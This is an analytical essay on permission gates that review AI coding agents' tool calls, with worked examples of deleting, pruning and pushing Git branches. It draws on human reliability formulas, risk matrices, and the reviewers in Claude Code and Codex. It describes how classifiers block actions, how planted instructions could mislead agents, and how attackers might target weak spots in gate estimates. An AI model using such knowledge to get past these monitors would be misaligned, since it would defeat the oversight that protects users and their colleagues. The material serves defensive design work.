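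On the cases Anthropic had not seen, the classifier caught about half of what it had previously missed and missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. The improvement therefore didn't come only from fitting the examples Apollo had shared. But Anthropic made the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless actions the strengthened classifier blocked in these tests, so some of the improvement may have come from greater strictness.

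The rules Anthropic added alongside the facts were probably important. Learning that a file belongs to Alex, for example, helps a reviewer only if the reviewer also knows whether Alex's files are off limits. In the common procedure of Yang and colleagues, facts alone did little to reduce misses. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of out-of-bounds actions. They missed 62% when they could also read tool outputs, and 59% when they also saw the target's current attributes, such as its owner and status, though needless blocks fell from 25% to 16%. Once the requests stated the limits, the same additions cut misses from 9% to 2% and then to 1%.

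Seeing more of the conversation can also make a reviewer more suspicious without making it better at telling harmful actions from safe ones. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied commands whose effects depend on files in the project. For example, "make clean" normally removes files that a program can regenerate, but the project's build file defines what it deletes, and a badly written one could delete the source code. They built 102 tasks in which such a command did damage and paired each with a safe task that had the same request and command.

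A reviewer that saw only the command let harm through in 44.1% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 52.0% of the safe ones. When the reviewer saw the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but needless blocks rose to 61.8% of the safe ones. The reviewer had become stricter, but it still lacked the fact that distinguished the dangerous version of a task from the safe one.

Wu and colleagues ran each command in a sandbox first and gave the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer refused, the system restored the earlier state. With the full conversation and the report, harm fell to 7.8% and needless blocks to 1.0%. Asking a model to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9% but left needless blocks at 61.8%, apparently because the reviewer remained unsure.

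With the report, a reviewer that saw the command but none of the conversation did even better, with 1.0% harm and no needless blocks. The effects alone were enough to decide because the user never wanted the destructive effects in these tasks. A gate would still need to know what the user wants in a case like login-test, where the user wants the deletion. A trial run also can't safely reproduce an effect on an outside system. It can show which files a cleanup would remove, but actually running a push to a public repository would publish the code.

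### Applying the checklist to the three calls

| Factor | Delete login-test | Clean up old branches | Push finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Names the action and the target | Doesn't mention deletion or the remote | Covers a push, but not publishing confidential code |
| Source of the parameters | The user | The agent, which built the pattern | The agent, if the user didn't name the repository |
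| Ownership | The user | Possibly several colleagues | Depends on the repository |
| Destination | None | None | Unknown until someone checks |
| Environment | The user's own machine | Shared remote | Shared remote |
| Sensitivity | No data leaves the machine | No new data leaves the machine | Confidential code |
| State at stake | Work on one branch | Colleagues' work | None, if the push only adds work |
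| Chance that the call is wrong | Low | High | High if the repository is public, otherwise low |
| Size of the loss | Small | Large | Large if the repository is public, otherwise small |

The gate should allow the deletion of login-test, because the user chose everything that matters about it. The answer might change if the agent added something of its own, such as forcing the deletion after Git refused it because the branch held unmerged work. The user might not have known about that work, so a short question would be reasonable, though the original request arguably covers the forced deletion too.

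In the cleanup, the user didn't specify whether to delete anything, which branches count as old, or whether to include the remote. The agent decided all of this itself, and a mistake would affect colleagues. More facts about the branches would help, but they couldn't establish what the user meant. The agent should instead list the branches it proposes to delete, with their owners, and ask the user. A reply such as "yes, delete those six from the remote" would authorize both the action and the targets. The reviewer must be able to read the list to determine which branches "those six" refers to.

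By default, Anthropic allows an agent to push to the repository it is working in. This default excludes branches with names such as "production" or "release", because pushing to them may put the code into live use. If the code is confidential, the harness should look up the repository's visibility just before the push and tell the reviewer, which is more useful than asking the user. If the repository is private and everyone with access is allowed to see the code, the push can go ahead. If it is public, the user's request to push finished work doesn't show that the user meant to publish it.

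## Choosing a formula: what human reliability analysis offers

A reviewer who works through the seven factors for a tool call often finds some facts that favor allowing it and others that don't. For example, the user may have named the action but not the target, and the target may be on a shared server. Analysts of human error have long had to combine such mixed facts into one number, and a gate designer can borrow their formulas.

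Most of the formulas adjust a nominal error probability for the performance shaping factors that apply. Many methods express the adjustment as a multiplier, so if errors are five times as common under time pressure, the multiplier is 5. The methods differ mainly in what they do when several factors apply at once.

Suppose the nominal error probability is 0.01 and three adverse factors have multipliers of 10, 5 and 5. Each method has its own factors and multipliers, so no analyst would use the same three multipliers in all of them. Doing so here shows how the formulas behave, but not which method is most accurate.

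### SPAR-H

Risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use a method called SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis. It has two nominal error probabilities: 0.01 for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking up to the decision to act, and 0.001 for simple actions such as pressing a button. Its eight factors are available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. The analyst multiplies everything together:

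P = N × M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ

Here P is the estimated error probability, N is the nominal error probability, and M₁ to Mₙ are the multipliers for the n factors. A multiplier above 1 raises the estimate, and one below 1 lowers it.

In the example, 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 5 is 2.5, which can't be a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for this. If C is the product of all the multipliers, the corrected formula is:

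P = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

With C at 250, this gives 2.5 / 3.49, or about 0.72.

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds instead of the probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 250 gives 250 to 99, which is a probability of 250/349, again about 0.72. The result can approach 1 but never reach it.

The method's guides differ on when to use the correction. The 2005 manual uses it when three or more factors are adverse, while *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) uses it when the uncorrected result would be greater than one. Applying the correction only in some cases can make the estimate fall as conditions get worse. With a nominal probability of 0.01 and a combined multiplier of 99, the uncorrected estimate is 0.99. If the multiplier rises to 101, the correction takes effect and the estimate drops to about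 0.5. The three-factor rule can cause a similar drop when a third adverse factor appears. A gate built this way could block one call and allow a more dangerous one. Using the correction for every call avoids the problem and hardly changes small estimates. With a single multiplier of 5, the estimate is 0.048 instead of 0.05.

SPAR-H also has a lower limit. Favourable conditions have multipliers below 1, and enough of them would push the estimate almost to zero. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum probability of 0.00001 for a single error, because at very low probabilities, events that the formula leaves out, such as the operator having a heart attack, begin to matter. A gate needs a minimum for the same reason, since the agent may be following injected instructions that nobody has noticed, however reassuring the context looks.

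### HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) has nine general types of task and 38 "error producing conditions", with multipliers from 1.02 to 17. Its use extends well beyond nuclear power. Bell and Williams, in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, list healthcare, rail, aviation and offshore engineering among the fields that have used it over 30 years. HEART multiplies as SPAR-H does, but the analyst first scales each multiplier by how far its condition applies:

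P = N × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × … × [(Mₙ − 1) × Aₙ + 1]

Each A is a number from 0 to 1. When A is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the condition has no effect. When A is 1, the condition's full multiplier applies. If A is 0.5 for each of the three conditions in the example, the multipliers fall from 10, 5 and 5 to 5.5, 3 and 3, and the estimate is about 0.50. If A is 1 for all three, the estimate is again 2.5, because HEART has no correction for estimates above 1.

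*Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) describes A as essentially the likelihood that the condition is present. On that reading, the bracket is an average. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 10 or 1, the bracket equals 5.5. This would suit a reviewer who isn't sure whether a branch belongs to a colleague. But an analyst could also use A for a condition that is definitely present but mild, and the formula treats the two cases alike. A gate should distinguish them, because it can look up who owns the branch, but no lookup will make a slightly vague request clearer.

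### SLIM

The Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), from the mid-1980s, has no standard multipliers. A panel of experts decides how important each factor is and then rates the task on it. The analyst calculates:

S = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

log P = aS + b

Each W is a factor's weight, and the weights add to 1. Each R is the task's rating on that factor, with higher ratings for better conditions. S is the success likelihood index. The constants a and b convert the index into a probability, and the analyst finds them from at least two tasks whose error probabilities are known.

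SLIM's formula doesn't use the example's multipliers, so it needs its own inputs. Suppose the three factors have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the task's ratings on them, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The index is then 0.2. Suppose also that a task with an index of 1 is known to fail 1% of the time and a task with an index of 0.5 fails 10% of the time. Using base-ten logarithms, a is −2 and b is 0, so the estimated failure probability is 10 to the power −0.4, or about 0.40.

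Baweja and colleagues classify SLIM as an additive method, which is correct for its index. But the index is linear in the logarithm of the error probability, so adding to the index multiplies the probability. In this example, any change that lowers the index by 0.1 makes an error about 1.6 times as likely, whatever the other ratings are. SLIM therefore affects probability more like SPAR-H does than like an additive method would.

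*BN-SLIM*, which proposes a modified version of SLIM, criticises the original for relying too heavily on expert judgment for its weights and ratings, and for ignoring possible dependencies between the tasks in an operation. There is no time to convene a panel of experts for each call, but a team could set the weights once and have the reviewing model supply the ratings. SLIM's calibration step is worth copying in any case, because a reviewer's score of 0.7 can't be read as a probability until someone has checked how often calls with that score turn out to be wrong. Two tasks with known error probabilities are enough to draw the calibration line but not to test whether a straight line fits, so a team should use many more.

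### IDHEAS-ECA

The newest of the four methods treats some conditions as causes of error and others as things that make an error more likely. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, considers five ways for a task to fail. People may fail to detect something, to understand it, to decide correctly, to carry out the action, or to coordinate with another team. For each of these the analyst calculates a base probability from three conditions, namely how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the situation is, and how complex the task is:

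B = 1 − (1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)(1 − B₃)

B₁, B₂ and B₃ are the error probabilities for the three conditions, and B is the chance that at least one condition leads to an error if they act independently. This is sometimes called a probabilistic sum. Combining 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.28, slightly less than 0.3, because both errors may happen at once. The result cannot exceed 1.

Seventeen other factors, including noise, fatigue and training, then modify the base probability:

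P = B × [1 + (M₁ − 1) + … + (Mₙ − 1)] / K

Each M is again a multiplier, which the NRC calculates by dividing people's error rate under a condition by their error rate without it. K is a recovery factor that accounts for the chance of correcting the error in time, and it is 1 unless the analyst has a reason to change it. Finally, the analyst combines the probabilities of the different ways of failing with another probabilistic sum.

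The bracket is 1 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 18, so a base probability of 0.01 for one way of failing gives an estimate of 0.18.

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product | 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 5 | 2.5, not a probability |
| SPAR-H with its correction | 2.5 / 3.49 | About 0.72 |
| HEART, each factor half applicable | 0.01 × 5.5 × 3 × 3 | About 0.50 |
| IDHEAS-ECA | 0.01 × (1 + 9 + 4 + 4) | 0.18 |

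SLIM's 0.40 doesn't belong in this comparison because it comes from different inputs. HEART's figure is lower than SPAR-H's partly because the HEART calculation applies its factors at only half strength.

Adding the modifiers keeps estimates lower, but they can still exceed 1. In an appendix, Baweja and colleagues combined the three most severe modifiers for each type of failure with a range of base probabilities, giving 3,671 scenarios per type. The estimate exceeded 1 in about 2% of scenarios for failures of coordination, 20% for detection, 28% for action, 80% for decisions and 86% for understanding. The highest estimate was nearly 48. The main text gives a range of about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, which doesn't match the appendix. The scenarios were severe by design, so these percentages don't show how often an ordinary analysis would produce an estimate above 1.

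The appendix recommends passing the estimates through an S-shaped curve that keeps them in the same order and leaves the base probability unchanged when no modifiers apply. The guidance for an older method called CREAM recommends a simpler remedy, capping estimates at 1. This would be worse for a gate, because every call with an estimate above 1 would look equally likely to be wrong.

### Multiplying or adding

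Suppose heat and noise both cause errors. If their effects add, noise causes the same number of extra errors in a hot room as in a cool one. If they multiply, noise raises the error rate by the same proportion in both rooms, so it causes more extra errors in the hot one.

The choice between adding and multiplying matters most when a call has several mild warning signs. One factor with a multiplier of 10 raises the nominal probability tenfold under either rule. Three factors with multipliers of 4 also raise it tenfold if their effects add (1 + 3 + 3 + 3), but 64-fold if they multiply. A gate that multiplies will therefore be much stricter than one that adds when the request is a little vague, the agent chose an option itself and the target is on a shared server, even if none of these is very worrying alone.

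The NRC commissioned the review by Baweja and colleagues partly to find out whether IDHEAS-ECA had good grounds for adding its modifiers together. The reviewers read the documentation of earlier methods and the research on combined factors, and interviewed eight developers and researchers. Most of the methods multiply their modifiers, but the people interviewed generally acknowledged that multiplying had no strong mathematical justification. They had mostly followed earlier practice, in particular the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a handbook method from 1983. Some also liked that multiplying gives higher, more cautious estimates.

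Experiments, however, tend to support adding the effects of factors rather than multiplying them. Studies of stresses such as heat and noise had mixed results, but generally suggested that the effects add, and very rarely found a combined effect greater than the sum. Two studies of job performance also found no sign that ability and conscientiousness interact. HEART multiplies its factors, but its developer knew of no evidence that factors have a combined effect greater than the sum of their separate effects. SLIM's developer tried a range of models and said that non-linear ones had not predicted better than simple linear ones.

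A developer of a nuclear version of HEART, however, recalled data in which several factors together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Groth's *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors* uses statistical analysis to look for "error contexts", particular combinations of factors that raise the chance of error beyond the net effect of each acting alone. It also proposes a model that updates probabilities from data and could replace the linear calculations. If such combinations are common, neither a plain sum nor a plain product will be right, because the effect depends on which factors occur together.

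All but one of the people interviewed thought the factors were interdependent. Baweja and colleagues conclude that addition is appropriate if factors are independent and multiplication may be appropriate if they are not, and they call for experiments on sets of three factors. This rule is less helpful than it sounds, since SPAR-H and HEART both assume independence and multiply anyway. It also covers two separate issues. Factors may tend to occur together, or one may change the effect of another, and only the second bears directly on whether to add or multiply. (The first can lead an analyst to count the same influence twice.)

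The additive form has somewhat better experimental support. But most of the studies tested only one or two factors at a time, and all of them tested people, so the evidence isn't enough to decide which form a gate should use.

The developers also had little need to settle the question. Several told the reviewers that they cared more about finding the important influences than about the exact number. The developer of HEART said that a result above one generally pointed to a serious problem that needed attention. In a nuclear plant, an analyst can question a result and look again, and the wider risk assessment allows for considerable uncertainty. A gate compares each estimate with a threshold and acts within seconds, usually without anyone checking the estimate. An overestimate in a plant study may lead to an extra safeguard, but in a gate it leads to a needless block or another prompt.

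### From the chance of error to expected harm

All four formulas estimate how likely someone is to make a mistake, but not how much damage the mistake would do. This is not a problem in a nuclear plant, where the rest of the risk assessment covers the damage. *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, a paper on digital control rooms, explains that a full assessment determines what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. Human reliability analysis helps estimate the likelihood.

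A tool hazard rating mostly describes the consequences, so using it as a nominal error probability would put a measure of loss where the formula needs a measure of chance. A better starting point for a gate is expected harm:

H = p × L

The expected harm of allowing a call is H = p × L, where p is the probability that the call is wrong, given the task context, and L is the average loss if it is wrong, given the tool and the target. Multiplication is more than a convention here, because the loss occurs only if the call is wrong. If p is 0.1 and L is 100, the expected harm is 10.

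| Input | What it can contribute to p | What it can contribute to L |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | An estimate, given new nominal probabilities and multipliers for agents | Nothing |
| HEART | The same, with allowance for conditions that apply only in part | Nothing |
| SLIM | An estimate, after calibration on calls with known error rates | Nothing |
| IDHEAS-ECA | An estimate that joins separate causes, with modifiers measured on agents | Nothing |
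| Tool hazard rating | Nothing | An upper estimate, based on the worst credible effect |

Treating potential loss as a probability can hide large differences between tools. Suppose a designer gives a dangerous tool a "nominal probability" of 0.1 and a milder tool 0.01, to show that the first could do ten times as much damage. With the combined multiplier of 250 from the example, the SPAR-H correction gives 0.97 for the first and 0.72 for the second. The tenfold difference almost disappears because the correction keeps every result below 1. That is right for a probability, which cannot exceed 1, but not for a loss. If the designer multiplies by the loss after the correction instead, the difference remains tenfold.

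Because the hazard rating reflects the worst credible effect, a gate that uses it for L will overstate the expected harm of most calls. The reviewer can lower the estimate by checking the actual target. For example, if login-test is already merged, the loss from deleting it is close to zero.

The equation also needs numbers that show how many times worse one loss is than another, which ratings of low, medium and high don't provide. If a designer scores them 1, 2 and 3, a high-hazard call with a 10% chance of being wrong gets the same result as a low-hazard call with a 30% chance. That would be badly wrong if the high-hazard call could publish a company's source code and the low-hazard one could only misplace a temporary file.

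Some losses convert fairly easily into hours of repair work. Suppose an agent is cleaning up old branches, and a reviewer estimates a 0.1 chance that the user didn't want anything deleted, a 0.5 chance that the user meant only local branches, and a 0.2 chance that the pattern matches a branch someone still needs. Any one of these would make the call wrong, so the first step of IDHEAS-ECA is a good way to combine them, and it gives 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.64. If repairs would take 40 hours, the expected harm is about 26 hours. For login-test, a 1% chance of error and a loss of eight hours give an expected harm of about five minutes. The probabilities are invented, but the gap is so wide that even large errors in them wouldn't change which call has the greater expected harm.

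The loss from published code is harder to express in hours. The repository's visibility also affects both the chance that a push is wrong and the loss if it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the repository is public. If it is, the push has a 90% chance of being wrong and a loss of 1,000 units. If it is private, the chance is 1% and the loss is 10. The gate should calculate the expected harm for each case and then average the results, weighted by the probability of each case, which gives about 90. Averaging the chances and the losses separately and then multiplying gives only about 11, because it ignores that the high chance and the high loss occur together. The gate should also calculate harm case by case for any other fact that affects both terms, such as who owns the target.

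The equation doesn't cover every reason to block a call. If a user knowingly asks for something that harms other people, p would be low. Rules that the user cannot override, like Anthropic's firmest blocks, have to operate separately from any estimate of p.

### Multipliers for operators and for agents

The ready-made multipliers transfer worst of any part of these methods. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis to THERP's median estimate for control-room staff diagnosing a problem within 30 minutes. The 0.001 for an action comes from a 1975 reactor safety study, which used that figure for operating the wrong switch, and from similar tasks in THERP.

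The developers took most of the original multipliers from THERP's tables by deciding which THERP tasks best matched each SPAR-H factor. Where THERP had nothing suitable, they used their own judgment. The first version gave an unfit operator a deliberately cautious multiplier of 25, and gave poor teamwork a multiplier of 10 by analogy with poor training and missing procedures. The multipliers below 1 for favourable conditions came later and have no direct link to THERP or other data. Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the underlying data may not combine by multiplication as the method requires.

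None of these numbers measures how often a language model makes errors such as deleting the wrong branch. Some of the factors have rough counterparts for an agent, which may also have poor instructions, a complex task or confusing tools, but fatigue, heat and fitness for duty do not. Even where a counterpart exists, there is no reason to expect the same multiplier.

The NRC's definition of its modifiers does transfer, because anyone can measure an error rate with and without a condition. In the experiment by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, for example, vagueness about the target raised the share of runs with wrong targets from 9.6% to 75.1%, a multiplier of about 7.8. The multiplier for vagueness about the action is about 1.6.

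Applying both multipliers to the 9.6% gives nearly 120% if they multiply and about 81% if they add. Neither figure is a proper prediction, because the 9.6% already includes some requests with a vague action. But the calculation shows that when the starting error rate is high, multiplying by just two adverse factors can push the result above 100%. In SPAR-H, this usually takes several adverse factors because the nominal probabilities are so low.

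Agents also make it easier to find out which rule is right. Baweja and colleagues found no systematic experiments on combinations of factors, and experiments with plant crews are slow and expensive. An agent can repeat the same task in a test environment hundreds of times. With three conditions, each present or absent, a team can measure the error rate for all eight combinations. If one combination's error rate is much higher than the formula predicts, the team can give it its own estimate instead of using a sum or a product. The measurements would apply only to the model and tools tested, so the team would have to repeat them when either changed.

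Human reliability methods mostly assume that operators are trying to do the right thing and sometimes fail. That assumption fits overeagerness and honest mistakes, but an attacker who plants instructions in a web page will look for the conditions in which the gate's estimate is lowest. Error rates measured in ordinary use can't be used to estimate how often such an attack would succeed, so p needs a separate allowance for attacks whenever the agent has read outside material. A team can combine the probabilities of ordinary error and successful attack with a probabilistic sum, as long as it estimates the attack probability from tests in which someone is actively trying to mislead the agent.

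## Choosing between one score, a two-way table and ordered rules

Few teams have measured how often their agent's calls go wrong or how much harm each kind of mistake does, so few can calculate expected harm. More often, a gate has to make a decision from two rough ratings, one for the tool and one for the task context. It can combine them into one score and compare the score with a threshold, look up the pair in a table, or apply a list of rules in a set order.

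### Merging the ratings into one score

Suppose a reviewer rates each call's tool and context from 1 to 5, with 5 the most dangerous. Both deletions get a 4 for the tool because they destroy something. The push gets a 2, a typical rating for an everyday operation that only adds data.

| Call | Tool | Context | Product | Maximum | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the local branch login-test | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Allow |
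| Delete many branches on the remote | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | Ask |
| Push confidential code to a public repository | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Block |

If the gate multiplies the ratings and stops every call that scores 12 or more, it lets the push through. If it takes the higher rating and stops every call that scores 4 or more, it stops the push but also the harmless deletion of login-test. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because both deletions score 4 under this rule and only one of them should run unchecked.

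A threshold of 10 on the product would sort these three calls correctly. But it would also stop any call with a tool rating of 5 and a context rating of 2, such as a reset of a test database that the user asked for by name. That call scores 10, the same as the push, so a gate that uses only the score can't treat the two differently.

A careful rater would judge the push by its worst credible effect and give it at least a 4. With a 4, the product is 20 and the gate stops it. But the higher rating applies to every push, so a push to a private repository with a context rating of 3 now scores 12, and the gate stops it too.

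The context rating alone would also sort the three calls correctly, but only because none of them pairs a vague request with a harmless tool.

### Why labels such as "high" can't be multiplied

Labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" only put calls in order, and ratings from 1 to 5 usually do no more. Any increasing set of numbers represents the labels equally well, but the choice of numbers can change which call scores higher when the tool and context ratings are multiplied. Suppose one call has a high tool rating and a low context rating, and another is medium on both. If low, medium and high are 1, 2 and 3, the products are 3 and 4, so the second call scores higher. If they are 1, 2 and 5, the products are 5 and 4, so the first call scores higher.

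Adding the ratings is valid if each step multiplies the underlying quantity by a fixed factor. Suppose one step up in the tool rating means ten times the loss, and one step up in the context rating means ten times the chance that the call is wrong. The ratings are then logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the loss by the chance that the call is wrong. The three calls score 5, 8 and 7, and a threshold of 7 separates the deletion of login-test from the other two.

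Multiplying such ratings underrates calls whose danger lies almost entirely in one of the two, because for any given sum the product is largest when the two numbers are equal. A call rated 4 and 3 has the same sum as the push, rated 2 and 5, and therefore the same expected harm, but its product is 12 and the push's is 10. A gate with a threshold of 12 would stop that call and allow the push.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) examined the tables that many organisations use to prioritise risks from rough ratings of frequency and severity. Cox showed that a typical table may correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks, partly because very different risks get the same rating. A table can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, suppose chance and loss are each scored from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 count as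 low. A risk that scores 0.45 on both is rated low on both, although its expected harm is about 0.20. A risk with a chance of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 gets a higher priority because its chance is rated high, but its expected harm is only 0.09.

These reversals matter most when more severe risks tend to be less frequent. Cox found that a table can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Agents' tool calls may follow this pattern to some extent, since people probably word a request more carefully when they know the action is dangerous.

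### Looking up the pair in a table

Cox was criticising tables, so replacing a score with a table doesn't by itself avoid the problem. The ratings are just as coarse. But a table's designer chooses the verdict for each pair of ratings directly, without doing arithmetic on labels. A gate's task is also easier than that of the tables Cox studied, because it involves deciding what to do with each call without ranking all calls against one another.

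| Tool rating | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Context 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask |
| 2 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Ask | Block |
| 3 | Allow | Allow | Ask | Ask | Block |
| 4 | Allow | Ask | Ask | Ask | Block |
| 5 | Ask | Ask | Ask | Block | Block |

This table allows the deletion of login-test, requires a question about the remote branches and the test database, and blocks the push. No threshold on the product could reproduce these verdicts, because the test database and the push have the same product. The table also requires a question for ratings of 5 and 1, whose product is 5, but allows a call with ratings of 3 and 2, whose product is 6.

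A designer who fills in the cells by hand can make careless mistakes. They can find many of them by checking that raising either rating never makes the verdict more lenient.

A larger problem is that a single context rating combines facts that call for different responses. An action might get a 5 because the user never asked for it, which a question could resolve, or because the destination is public, which the harness should look up. One remedy is to put authorization on one axis of the table and everything else about the danger on the other.

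### How Codex moved from a score to a table

OpenAI has tried both designs in Codex. The agent runs most commands in a sandbox without review, and a call needs approval mainly when it would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox has no network access, and the folder where Git keeps a repository's history is read-only. All three example calls should therefore need approval, since deleting a local branch changes that folder and the other two calls need the network. A fixed tool rating can also trigger approval. Codex always requires approval for an outside tool annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only.

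OpenAI introduced the automatic reviewer in March 2026 with a code change titled *Add guardian approval MVP*. This first version based its verdict on a single score. A model returned a risk level, a risk score from 0 to 100, a rationale and a list of evidence, and the harness approved the call if the score was below 80. If the review failed or took longer than 90 seconds, the harness recorded a score of 100 and denied the call. The risk level appeared in the message to the user but had no effect on the verdict.

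Under this design, the user's consent could affect the verdict only by changing the score. OpenAI first instructed the reviewer to treat an explicit request for the exact action or target as a signal that "materially lowers risk", but not by enough to override clear concerns about exfiltration or damage to the system. OpenAI then told the reviewer to mark such an action as low or medium risk, and to do the same if the user approved it after learning of the concrete risk. A vague statement of intent still wouldn't override the most serious concerns.

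The same revision told the reviewer to score any action that clearly causes major destruction at 80 or more. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a production database and gives its name. The destruction calls for a score of at least 80, but the explicit request calls for low or medium risk. Although other parts of the instructions favor respecting the user's approval, the reviewer still has to combine both judgments in one number. That makes the score hard to interpret, because a 40 could mean that the action is harmless, or that it is disastrous and the user asked for it.

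By April 2026 the reviewer reported the two judgments separately. Vaughan's blog post *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* lists the possible values as low, medium, high or critical for risk, and unknown, low, medium or high for user authorization. In Vaughan's example, the reviewer rates a command that would grant administrator rights to an account as high risk and low authorization, and denies it. A reader of that record can see that the user's consent was missing, which a single score of 85 would not have shown.

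OpenAI's documentation gives a rule that amounts to a small table:

| Risk level | Without enough user authorization | With enough user authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Can proceed when policy allows | Can proceed when policy allows |
| High | Deny | Can proceed if no deny rule matches |
| Critical | Deny | Deny |

The reviewer assigns the risk level here after looking at the target and the data, so it isn't a tool hazard rating. But keeping consent separate from risk lets the reviewer record that deleting a production database is high risk and that the user clearly asked for it, without understating either.

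In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Codex's reviewer could approve medium-risk actions beyond the user's stated limits because authorization affects the verdict only when the risk is high. Adding a column for actions the user has ruled out, with a denial in every row, would fix this.

### Ordered rules in Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code doesn't combine ratings at all. It takes each call through a series of steps, and most calls leave the series early:

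1. **Fixed rules.** The user's own permission rules apply first, apart from the very broad ones that auto mode sets aside. Claude Code also has a built-in list of tools that can't change anything outside the agent's own plans, such as those for reading files and searching text. These run at once.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can write and edit files in the project folder without further review.
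3. **The classifier.** Everything else goes to a model, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and any attempt to start another agent.

The first two steps are crude hazard ratings, because they depend on the kind of tool and where it acts. Only the third step depends on what the user asked for.

The classifier first checks the action against the block rules. Anthropic supplies more than twenty, in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting things without reason, and bypassing review or affecting other people. If a rule matches, the classifier looks for an exception. The default exceptions are narrow and include installing packages that the project already lists and pushing to the branch the agent is working on. Finally, it checks whether the user authorized the action.

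To save time, the classifier makes a quick pass first. It answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to lean toward blocking. If it flags a call, the same model reviews the same material and reasons before it decides. This second pass removes most of the needless blocks but lets through a few more calls that should have been blocked.

When the classifier blocks a call, Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

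All three example calls go through the shell, so they would normally reach the classifier. The request to delete login-test should be specific enough for that call to pass. Deleting remote branches by a pattern falls under the rules against irreversible loss and against affecting others. No exception covers it, and "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize it.

The order of the rules matters for the push because pushing to the working branch is a default exception. If the classifier stopped at that exception, the confidential code would reach the public repository, so the destination check has to take priority. In a score, by contrast, enough reassuring facts can outweigh any dangerous one.

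### Denials that no context can lift

Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which block some actions regardless of exceptions or user consent. These cover data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets somewhere external. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve these actions, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. An organisation can add its own hard denies, which apply even when its staff ask for the action.

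Codex has a counterpart, the critical risk level. When a user overrides a denial, the reviewer considers that approval on the retry, but OpenAI says the reviewer can still deny the call if policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The main argument for hard denials is that Anthropic's classifier is worse at judging consent than at recognising danger. Consent can't change a hard denial, so misreading it does no harm, and an attacker gains nothing from a forged or misleading sign of approval.

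This inconveniences users who do want the action. Someone who has decided to release a private project as open source may find that auto mode won't publish it, however clearly they ask. That is tolerable for actions that are rare and quick to do by hand, but it would be a poor way to handle deleting branches, which people do every day.

A hard denial is also only as reliable as the step that recognises the action. Claude Code's classifier has to decide whether a given push counts as exfiltration, and if a user's permission rule allows every push, the call may never reach the classifier. Rules in ordinary code are more reliable when the condition is simple enough for code to check. For example, in Codex's network policy, a rule that denies a web domain always overrides one that allows it, without involving a model.

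Some rule engines always apply the strictest matching rule. When several of Codex's command rules match, OpenAI's rule checker returns the strictest decision. The software library ai-tool-guard collects every matching rule and ranks denial first, then human approval, then permission. A high-priority "allow" rule therefore can't override a low-priority "deny" rule. This protects users from accidentally weakening existing restrictions when they add a rule.

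But taking the strictest verdict is equivalent to taking the maximum of two ratings, and has the same weakness. If one rule requires confirmation for every branch deletion, no other rule can allow login-test to be deleted without it. The designer has to write the condition into the rule ("ask about branch deletions unless the user named the branch") or let a later step override the verdict, as Claude Code does. A reasonable compromise is to apply the strictest rule for hard denials and let specific consent override other blocks.

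### Writing a policy for each task

Fixed rules have to cover every task an agent might receive, so they tend to be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes a system called Conseca, in which a model writes a new policy for each task. The model does this before the agent acts, using the user's request and other trusted information. The policy states which tools the agent may use, what arguments they may take, and why. Ordinary code then checks each call against the policy.

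For "delete my local branch login-test", a policy could allow the agent to delete the branch with that exact name and do nothing else. The model that writes the policy doesn't receive the web pages and emails that the agent reads later, so instructions hidden in them can't loosen the rules. A person can also read the policy before the agent starts. In a small prototype for file and email tasks, Conseca's policies let the agent finish roughly as many tasks as a permissive fixed policy did, while denying inappropriate actions that the fixed policy allowed.

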